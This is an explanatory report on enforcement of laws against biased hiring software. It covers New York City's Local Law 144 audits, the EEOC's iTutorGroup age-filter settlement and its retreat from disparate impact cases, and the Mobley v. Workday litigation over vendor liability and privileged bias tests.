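*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examines how the city arrived at these rules, using the 46 public comments on the final draft and interviews with 17 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors. Civil society groups, including some of the paper's authors, had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies that sell or run hiring software wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. Vendors also asked for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over audits. One hiring platform proposed letting an internal team replace the independent auditor.

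Interviewees who knew how the law had been drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The phrase "substantially assist" was already in the law that the City Council passed in 2021, although Groves and colleagues describe it as a last-minute addition. The department's later rules added the three situations that define it. The comments show that industry got much of what it asked for, but not what the city would have done without the lobbying. A city agency might have had its own reasons to prefer a law with fewer companies to police.

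Another part of the definition received less attention. According to Groves and colleagues, a model counts only if the machine sets at least some of the weights given to different facts about an applicant. If a person chose all the weights, the formula needs no audit, even if that person chose them in order to discriminate, though other laws would still forbid the discrimination.

### Why some employers struggle to get an audit

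An employer that wants to comply may be unable to get the data for an audit. The city put the legal duty on employers partly because most vendors are based outside its jurisdiction, but vendors usually hold the records. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors worried about revealing trade secrets or sensitive data, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers made the data harder to obtain. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. In other cases, auditors had only limited access through a database or interface.

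This is another reason an audit may be missing, and Wright and colleagues do not list it separately. It would not excuse the employer, because the law forbids using a covered tool without a recent audit. But an employer mid-contract with an uncooperative vendor must either give up software it has paid for or break a law it has little reason to think anyone will enforce.

Auditors who obtained data still had problems with it. One explained that the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily select the rows that gave excellent results. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and argued that their tools therefore could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said that people still guessed them from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the US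 population is about half male and half female. If the client assigned each applicant a sex at random, the resulting impact ratio would be meaningless.

### What the state's auditors found

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's Office, which audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement system "ineffective".

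The department had relied mainly on complaints, and in those two years it received two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The state's auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints, and posing as applicants with a complaint about such a tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), published by RiskTemplate, a company that sells compliance templates, reports that three of the 12 calls went to the right place and eight went to the state's labour department. On the other call, the city told the caller to complain to the employer. With only 12 calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about half and nine-tenths, which is bad even at the low end. The system also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring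 tools.

The department had done one review without waiting for complaints, and it found one problem at 32 companies. The state's auditors later counted at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. One company could account for several of these, and nobody has established that any of them was a breach.

Timko and Schmidt explain that the department took the names of the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out employers that had published no audit, the group in which the most serious breaches would be.

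The department also had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these investigations and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice. DLA Piper reports that staff didn't follow the workbook or consult the office when they decided whether the companies had broken the law. This probably explains much of the difference between one problem and 17, because a reviewer has to understand an impact ratio to notice that an auditor has calculated it from the wrong data.

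### Whether applicants could have complained

The simplest explanation for there being only two complaints is that applicants cannot see the software that rejects them. The law requires employers to notify applicants, but an employer that ignores the law, or wrongly considers itself exempt, gives no notice, so the applicants with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to know it. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues pointed out that even an applicant who knows about the tool would struggle to prove a breach. The applicant would need to know how much weight the employer gave the score, which may not be written down anywhere.

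The misrouted calls can explain only a small part of the shortage of complaints. If real callers fared as badly as the test callers, the two complaints received would mean about eight attempts in two years, among all the people who applied for jobs in New York. Most people who might have complained evidently never tried. One likely reason is that applicants could not see the software. The department had also done little to tell the public about the law, and its website did not explain how to file this kind of complaint. Even a successful complaint would not help the person who made it, because Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, and a fine goes to the city without reopening the rejected application.

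Applicants' ignorance is a good explanation for the lack of complaints, but not for the department's results with the 32 companies, because those companies' audits were public and the department's own staff had examined them. Spotting many of the defects in published audits, such as the missing start dates that Gerchick and colleagues found, takes no inside knowledge. A perfect notice to every applicant would have produced more complaints, but the same staff would have handled them without the workbook or the technologists.

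Finding employers that have published nothing requires someone who can demand information. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively or to compel disclosure. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the state's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could subpoena a vendor's list of New York customers and compare it with the employers that have posted audits. The state's auditors tried a simpler method, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that sold or used such tools.

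A customer list would show which employers have the software, but not which ones rely on it enough for the law to apply. To determine that, an investigator would have to interview each employer's recruiters, watch them use the tool and read their instructions, which is slow. Most of this work would be unnecessary if the law covered every scoring tool.

### The department's reply and its record since

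The department told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for evidence beyond missing audits, which do not by themselves show a breach.

The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and accepted one in part. Timko and Schmidt list its main commitments as clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking, more use of the city's technologists, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. The department also agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documents in its investigations, methods it would need to decide whether a tool substantially assists a decision.

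However, the agency declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all of the potential violations the state had found, though it said it might look at some. If it kept to this position, the improved investigations would mostly reach employers named in complaints, which are very rare.

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. By November, according to the law firm WilmerHale, the department had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, which make complex data investigations more feasible. WilmerHale names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC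 moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, which would include Local Law 144.

Lack of resources is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2025. But most of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns consumer issues, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and the proposed rules it lists deal with fees and chatbots. It is hard to tell from this whether the new staff will spend much time on hiring tools.

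No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in the nearly three and a half years since enforcement began, although the city may have resolved some cases privately. The state's auditors found that the department rarely took enforcement action, documented it poorly, and did not check afterward whether employers had fixed the problems. A lawyer advising an employer with a bad audit still has no published penalty to compare with the risk of a lawsuit.

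## The iTutorGroup case and federal enforcement in the United States

New York City received almost no complaints about hiring tools, probably because applicants rarely learn why software rejected them. One applicant who did find out started the best-known federal case on hiring software. In early 2020, Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to iTutorGroup, three linked companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The software immediately rejected her. The trade publication HR Dive, citing the government's complaint, reported that she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

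Pincus took this to the EEOC, which tried to negotiate a settlement and then sued iTutorGroup in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The EEOC (2022) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The *Consent Decree* that settled the case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) gives the limits as "over" 55 and "over" 60.

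iTutorGroup denied all of the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It agreed to pay $365,000, half as back pay and half as damages, to people it had allegedly rejected because of age in March and April 2020. If 200 people had shared the money equally, each would have received $1,825 before tax. The real amounts depended on how many came forward and on how the EEOC chose to divide the fund.

### What else iTutorGroup agreed to

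Two sets of terms applied immediately:

- iTutorGroup must not reject or screen tutors by age or sex, ask for a date of birth before offering a job, or retaliate against anyone who complains. It may ask whether an applicant is over 18.
- It had to send a notice about the case to its directors, top executives and heads of human resources, and it must tell any potential buyer of the business.

The other main terms apply only if iTutorGroup starts hiring tutors in the United States again:

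- It must notify the EEOC at least 70 days in advance.
- It must send the EEOC its proposed anti-discrimination policies and complaints procedure, then adopt them and give them to staff and applicants.
- Managers and everyone involved in hiring must take a four-hour course from an approved outside trainer, and repeat it every year.
- The EEOC may inspect premises and records and interview staff, and the company must report discrimination complaints every six months.
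- The company must invite the people it rejected in March and April 2020 to reapply, interview those who do, and explain to the EEOC why it did not hire any of them who remain without an offer.

The decree lasts until September 2028, or until three years after hiring resumes if that is later. But iTutorGroup told the court that it had stopped using tutors in the United States and had no plans to start again, so most of these terms may never apply. None of them requires anyone to test the software. That is reasonable for a filter that cannot work once the company stops asking for dates of birth, but the same terms would do little about a model that could infer an applicant's age from a graduation year.

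### Why one pair of applications was enough

Pincus had used matched applications, which differ in only one characteristic. Hers got opposite results, so the date of birth was almost certainly the reason. She did not need access to the software or statistics about other applicants. A fixed age limit gives the same result every time, so a single pair is enough to detect it. An investigator who opens the program or its settings can also read the limit there. Finding out how many other people the company had rejected in the same way would have required its records.

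Nobody examined the software in court. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the two sides had agreed to investigate whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors before turning to the rejected applications, and they settled before that second stage. iTutorGroup spelled out only one defence in the decree, that its tutors were contractors and so not protected by the age discrimination law.

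A statistical model seldom leaves evidence like this. It usually combines many features into a score, and even if date of birth isn't one of them, career length can still act as a proxy for age. Suppose an older applicant loses 3 points out of 100 and the cut-off is 70. The loss changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise score 70, 71 or 72. If they make up 5% of applicants, a tester who submits one typical pair of applications, differing only in signs of age, has a 95% chance of seeing no difference in outcome. The tester would need 59 varied pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

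A different result in one pair may not prove much either, because even identical applications can get different results if a recruiter also helps decide or the vendor updates the model between them. The tester then has to count how many pairs favor each version. Suppose only the younger version advances in 12 pairs and only the older version in 3. If age made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

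It is also hard to decide which details of an application to change. A new date of birth has no effect on a model that does not use it. Moving the graduation year and deleting 15 years of jobs makes the applicant look younger but also less experienced, so the employer can attribute the result to experience. Outsiders must submit false applications one at a time, to systems that may detect a repeated name or phone number. A vendor, or an auditor with black-box access, could run thousands of pairs without these practical problems, but would still have to decide what to change.

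A New York City bias audit would probably have missed the iTutorGroup filter. Local Law 144 took effect three years too late and does not require audits to cover age. It might not have covered the software at all, because it applies to a tool only if the machine sets at least some of the weights, and a person had apparently chosen iTutorGroup's age limits. The comparison by sex might not have revealed the problem either. Suppose 10% of the women who applied were 55 or older, 5% of the men were 60 or older, and the software passed everyone else. The selection rates would be 90% and 95%, for an impact ratio of 0.95, even though the software had rejected every woman aged 55 to 59 and no man of the same age.

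### Whether it was an AI case

Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called the iTutorGroup case the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident database with an AI-generated entry on the case. The entry, *iTutorGroup Settles Age Discrimination Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Tool* (2023), overstates the EEOC's allegation by claiming that the company deliberately trained an AI system to exclude older applicants. The EEOC alleged only that the company programmed its software to reject them.

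The agency contributed to the confusion. In 2022 its chair, Charlotte Burrows, presented the lawsuit as an example of why the EEOC had launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness. But when the EEOC (2023) announced the settlement, it did not mention AI. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the complaint did not mention AI or machine learning either, and that rejecting people whose birth dates are already known requires neither. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, is right, since a spreadsheet filter could have rejected the same applicants.

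Seyfarth compares the case with other federal settlements over simple software. One group of cases began when a student noticed that a paid internship on a college recruiting platform was open only to US citizens. The Justice Department then found dozens more discriminatory postings on the platform and settled with 30 employers for more than $1.6 million in penalties. As in the iTutorGroup case, an applicant could see the rule, and an agency with more access found how widely employers had applied it.

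Whether iTutorGroup counts as an AI case affects how much experience the government has with such cases. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, although in 2024 it filed a brief supporting a private lawsuit against the vendor Workday. If so, the agency has never had to prove in court that a machine-learning model discriminated against applicants.

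### How the EEOC gave up disparate impact cases

Without a written rule or a revealing pair of applications, a case against a model will usually depend on a difference in outcomes between groups, which is evidence of disparate impact. The EEOC is now much less likely to bring such a case. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. According to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025), the order directed federal agencies to eliminate their reliance on disparate impact.

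The EEOC also removed its AI guidance, including a May 2022 document on how employers could avoid breaching disability law when using AI tools. It cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, whom Seyfarth calls critical for cases about unintentional discrimination by AI. Removing the guidance did not change the law. The job cuts may matter more, because a future administration could republish the guidance in a day but would need much longer to rebuild the staff.

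In a memo of 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its offices to close all pending charges (formal complaints by workers) that rested only on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that staff had until the end of September to close them and until the end of October to send "right to sue" letters. Each worker then had 90 days to file a federal lawsuit. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, writes that the agency's leaders could approve limited exceptions and that the EEOC will almost certainly not file disparate impact lawsuits itself. Charges that also allege intentional discrimination may continue, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

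Nobody outside the EEOC seems to know how many charges it closed. Newsday reports that the agency handled more than 88,000 charges of all kinds in 2024, but only some of these would have rested on disparate impact, and probably few of those concerned software.

One of the closed charges came from Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She argued that the company's quotas put women at a disadvantage by leaving drivers almost no time to use a bathroom. According to The Nation (2025), the EEOC had told her in December 2024 that it was "very interested" in her case. She sued the agency for dropping it. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in November 2025 because she had not shown an injury that the court could remedy. The dismissal did not settle whether the closures were lawful.

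### The position in late 2026

The retreat has since extended from individual charges to the rules and data behind them. Trump removed two Democratic commissioners in early 2025, leaving the EEOC without the quorum it needed to vote on major decisions for much of that year. A new Republican appointee restored the quorum, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*.

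In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending a yearly report in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency has required the report since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The report covers employees rather than rejected applicants, so it cannot directly show that a screening tool is biased, but it can help an investigator notice an employer whose workforce looks unusual.

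OPM, the federal government's personnel office, also removed references to the 1978 hiring guidelines from its rules after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional. The law firm NT Lakis expects the change to have little practical effect on private employers for now. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records, which software can easily screen for.

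The 1978 guidelines still seem to be in force, since no final vote to rescind them appears to have followed the White House review that began in October. In June 2026, the same month as the Justice Department's opinion, federal officials renewed approval for record-keeping under the guidelines until June 2029. DirectEmployers, an employers' association, therefore advises federal contractors to keep collecting data on applicants' sex and race.

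The EEOC still sues employers, and the law firm Littler counts about 97 of its lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before. An employer that programmed an age limit into its software today could still be sued, because a written age limit is intentional discrimination.

### The argument over disparate impact

The administration's main argument is that disparate impact liability causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may choose people by race to even out those results. OPM gives this as the reason the 1978 guidelines are unlawful, and the Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument. The EEOC also argues that its yearly workforce reports are unnecessary for enforcement, burden employers and may encourage discrimination.

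The incentive is real, especially if an agency treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. But unequal results alone do not decide a lawsuit, because the employer can defend its practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The argument is also weaker for hiring software than for many other practices. If a model lowers applicants' scores for an early graduation year that has nothing to do with the job, the vendor can remove that feature without considering any applicant's race or age.

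Critics reply that the agency has no authority to abandon this part of the law. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Nation accuses the EEOC of defying precedent and its own statute. Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Cross, challenged the policy under the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. Agencies may set priorities, but refusing a whole category of charges is harder to defend on that ground than giving some charges less attention.

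### What applicants and states can still do

An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring disparate impact lawsuits themselves, but without the EEOC's money or its power to demand records, as 2LT's *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025) notes. In a case about software, losing the power to demand records probably matters more. The EEOC could obtain an employer's data before deciding whether to sue. A private plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before she can obtain that data, using whatever evidence she can gather from outside the company.

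States can enforce their own discrimination laws, and some collect their own data. Massachusetts, Illinois and California require employers to report workforce demographics, pay or both, according to Littler, which expects other states to follow if the federal report ends. Illinois requires some of this information for each employee, so officials can make comparisons that company totals would not allow. But the state reports, like the federal one, cover only the people a company employs. To test a screening tool, a state would also need records of the applicants the tool rejected.

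## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of the screening software

The best-known private lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor, not the employers that used its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and has been rejected every time. He blames Workday's software, which he says discriminates by race, age and disability. Four more people over 40, who had each applied for hundreds of jobs with almost no success, later joined the suit.

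No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the two sides are still arguing about who can be part of the case and what evidence they can use.

Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If one application in 20 leads to an interview, someone who sends 100 applications has about a 0.6% chance of getting no interviews (0.95¹⁰⁰). But Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. At that interview rate, if a million applicants had each sent 100 applications, nearly 6,000 would have got no interviews by chance alone. The real number would probably be higher, because one person's applications tend to share the same weaknesses. To win, Mobley needs data on many applicants besides himself.

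### What the tools do

The tool that has been in dispute longest, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an applicant's résumé and compares them. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), employers see the result as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or the tool cannot produce one. Two other features, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight also measures how well an application matches a job. Fetch finds past applicants and suggests them to recruiters for new openings, so the people it leaves out may never learn of those openings.

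Each employer chooses whether to turn these features on. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An applicant has no obvious way to tell which of them use the AI features. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would help Workday against a claim of intentional discrimination, but less against a claim of disparate impact, because the tools could still rely on proxies such as career length.

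### Whether a vendor can be liable

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was none of these in Mobley's case and asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the lawsuit. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls a motion to dismiss a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file a second, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting it.

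In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Mobley had alleged that the employers delegated a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject, to Workday's software. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which made it plausible that no person had read his application. Lin wrote that software that recommends some candidates and rejects others is "participating in the decision-making process". She said the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age, because the employer alone would have chosen the criterion.

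*Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much Workday's AI automated and how much authority it had. Under this reasoning, a vendor would probably not be liable if its customer typed in iTutorGroup's age limits, but it might be if its model had learnt to give lower scores to people with long careers, even if no employer had asked for that.

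Lin also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had alleged only that Workday screened people who had already applied. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination as well, which left his claims of disparate impact.

Workday still disputes the factual basis of the ruling. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* quotes Workday's statement in court filings that it "does not screen prospective employees for customers". Lin had to assume the opposite at this stage, so Mobley still has to prove that Workday's software did what he alleges.

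### One age claim for applicants to many employers

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. The age discrimination law lets "similarly situated" people sue together in a collective action, which each person must choose to join. An ordinary class action covers everyone in the class unless they leave. The test at this first stage is easy to pass, because passing it only means that people receive a notice about the lawsuit. Once more evidence is available, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective. If the judge agrees, each person must sue alone.

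The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

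Workday objected that its tools do not recommend anyone, so nobody belonged to this group. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations" driven by AI. She added that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation even if the software cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation.

She left the two sides to discuss whether a "fair" or "good" label also counts as a denial. The answer could change the result of any statistical test. Suppose the tool labels 20 of 100 younger applicants "strong" and 40 "good", while 10 of 100 older applicants get "strong" and 50 get "good". If "good" counts as a denial, older applicants have an impact ratio of 0.5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1, because 60 people in each group were labeled "good" or "strong".

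Workday also argued that there was no common policy to challenge, because employers decide whether to use the AI features. Lin replied that the AI system was the "unified policy". She reasoned that if it disadvantaged people over 40, every member of the collective had competed on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave the results. She cited a lawsuit over promotions at Costco. Some Costco regions showed no sign of discrimination, but the judge in that case still accepted a national analysis because top management set the company's promotion practices. The comparison is imperfect, because Workday's customers have more say over its tools than a Costco region had over company policy. But Lin was deciding only whether to notify people, and she said Workday could later present evidence that its system does not operate in a unified way.

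The applicants also differed. Some had lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs, some had left signs of their age off their applications, and some had received interviews or offers. Lin held that an applicant who wants a court to stop a discriminatory practice needs to show only that she had to compete on unequal terms and intends to apply again, not that she would otherwise have got the job. An applicant's qualifications could matter later, when the court considers damages for each person.

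Finally, Workday warned that a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to keep people from learning about the case.

On 29 July 2025, Lin included in the collective applicants whom employers had assessed with the HiredScore features (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute*, 2025). Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product, which it had acquired later and which used different algorithms. According to a case summary by Charap and Houri (2023, since updated), Lin left these arguments for the later stage, when Workday could ask her to break up the collective.

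Applicants then needed a way to find out whether they qualified. The plaintiffs proposed showing them a list of all Workday's customers so they could pick the employers they had applied to. Workday replied that disclosing the list could harm its competitive position. In August 2025, Lin let Workday instead give an outside administrator the names of employers that had enabled the AI features, HR Dive reported. The court approved the final notice plan in December. More than 15,000 people have joined, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Workday warned about.

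### Workday's attempts to narrow the case in 2026

Workday made its most serious legal challenge in January 2026, when it argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have read the law this way. Workday added that Congress had considered amending the law to cover applicants but had not done so.

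Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. She wrote that the Supreme Court had turned down similar arguments based on failed amendments. She also relied on a 2017 decision from her own district holding that applicants can bring these claims. Workday argued that this decision no longer counted after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts must not defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear law just because that reading is reasonable. Lin replied that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. A court may still find an agency's view persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing position that the law protects applicants.

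Bussing calls some of Workday's arguments "sketchy" and guesses that its strategy is to fight everything and delay as much as possible. "Sketchy" seems an unfair description of the argument about applicants, since two appeals courts have accepted it. Their decisions do not bind California courts, but the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, could agree with them. Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The people who joined the collective may therefore spend years on a claim that a higher court later decides they could not bring.

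The March ruling also dismissed some claims under California law because some plaintiffs live elsewhere and had alleged nothing tying their cases to the state. The plaintiffs amended the complaint to say that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters. At a June hearing, Lin called Workday's resistance "odd" because its argument seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states instead. On 22 June she let the claims proceed, even for applicants outside California, as MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reported.

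The California ruling could matter a great deal if Workday wins its appeal on the federal age law, because the state claims have a separate legal basis. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California law where the employer would not be. Lin rejected this too, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* from Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, because an agent that carries out hiring functions for an employer in California can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

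One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, also got her disability claim back. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint included no facts about how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. She now alleges that gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave can be proxies for illness. Bussing had doubted that a screening tool could detect cancer or asthma from a job application. Lin has not decided whether the new explanation is plausible, because Workday argued only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add it.

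Workday did get two theories removed that the plaintiffs had added without permission. One alleged discrimination against Asian American applicants, and the other would have made Workday liable as an employer for its own hiring.

### The bias tests that Workday did not have to disclose

While Judge Lin was deciding which claims could proceed, the plaintiffs were doing little to gather evidence for them. Their request to certify a class was due on 16 January 2026, and a week before that they asked for another six months. Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had received a customer list in October but had not subpoenaed any employers, and they seemed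 not to have downloaded some of the documents Workday had sent. Lin cancelled the deadline and told them to explain the delay.

The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's own bias tests in 2025. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, first considered the request in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025). The plaintiffs wanted data on the group membership of people in the datasets Workday had used to test its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed but claimed attorney-client privilege over other internal data and audit documents. A bias test needs some way to assign people to groups, so Workday may have estimated applicants' groups or used a different dataset for the privileged tests.

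On 29 May 2026, Beeler ruled on whether attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests. The privilege covers communications about legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide its sales figures by emailing them to a lawyer. Beeler had to decide whether a bias test was closer to a communication or a fact.

The plaintiffs said the material was a set of facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, they argued that data scientists had written the code and that regulations, not lawyers, had determined what to test. They dismissed Workday's approach as "parking an attorney on a datafile". In a detailed declaration submitted by Workday, one of its in-house lawyers said that lawyers had curated the data for the tests, that the purpose was to obtain legal advice, that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it, and that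 Workday had never submitted the results to a regulator.

Beeler accepted Workday's account and held that the privilege protected the test data, the code and the results. She relied on a 2004 decision from Georgia, *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, which distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. If a lawyer asked for a test of Candidate Skills Match that compared warehouse job applicants over 55 with all the others, the employers' records of those applicants would be raw data. The choice of warehouse jobs and of 55 as the cutoff would show an opponent what the lawyer was worried about.

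This reasoning applies better to the data and results than to the code. A program that calculates selection rates is mostly standard arithmetic, and it may show little of a lawyer's thinking unless it also lists the groups and jobs to compare. According to the lawyer Favro in *AI Governance*, Beeler agreed that the code was technical but held that this made no difference because lawyers had guided the testing. She also found that the tests were relevant to the case, though not the best evidence of disparate impact.

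Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned its bias testing, and the plaintiffs argued that a company could not advertise tests and then keep them secret. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes Beeler's answer that invoking "the mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive privilege. The plaintiffs also argued, unsuccessfully, that Workday had lost the privilege by giving its 2023 test data for Spotlight to an outside auditor and by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024.

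Workday's position would change if it told the court that its tests had found no bias. Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants in such cases, warns them never to use favourable conclusions as a defence unless they are willing to hand over the data. Lin upheld Beeler's decision on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned".

Lawyers disagree about how much the plaintiffs received. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) says that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. Maatman and colleagues and Houston Harbaugh report that Beeler protected the test data. The first account may refer to raw records rather than the selection Workday's lawyers made from them.

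### Why the plaintiffs could not simply run their own test

When a document is privileged, the other side can usually still get the same facts elsewhere. Here the most useful facts are in the records of who applied, what label the software gave them and what happened next. Workday stores these records on its platform, but the same order of 29 May held that the company does not have to produce them.

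In a federal lawsuit, a company must hand over documents within its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the standard Workday contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The contract allows Workday to disclose this content when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. But customers could go to court to try to block the disclosure. Beeler concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the content on demand and therefore did not control it.

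Lin had been more optimistic a year earlier, when she was considering how to notify applicants. She noted that Workday hosted the data and that its contracts had an exception for court orders. Workday had also confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score with the customer's consent.

The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, but they would have to do so one company at a time. Some of the employers they approached told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution, but this does not oblige Workday or its customers to provide anything.

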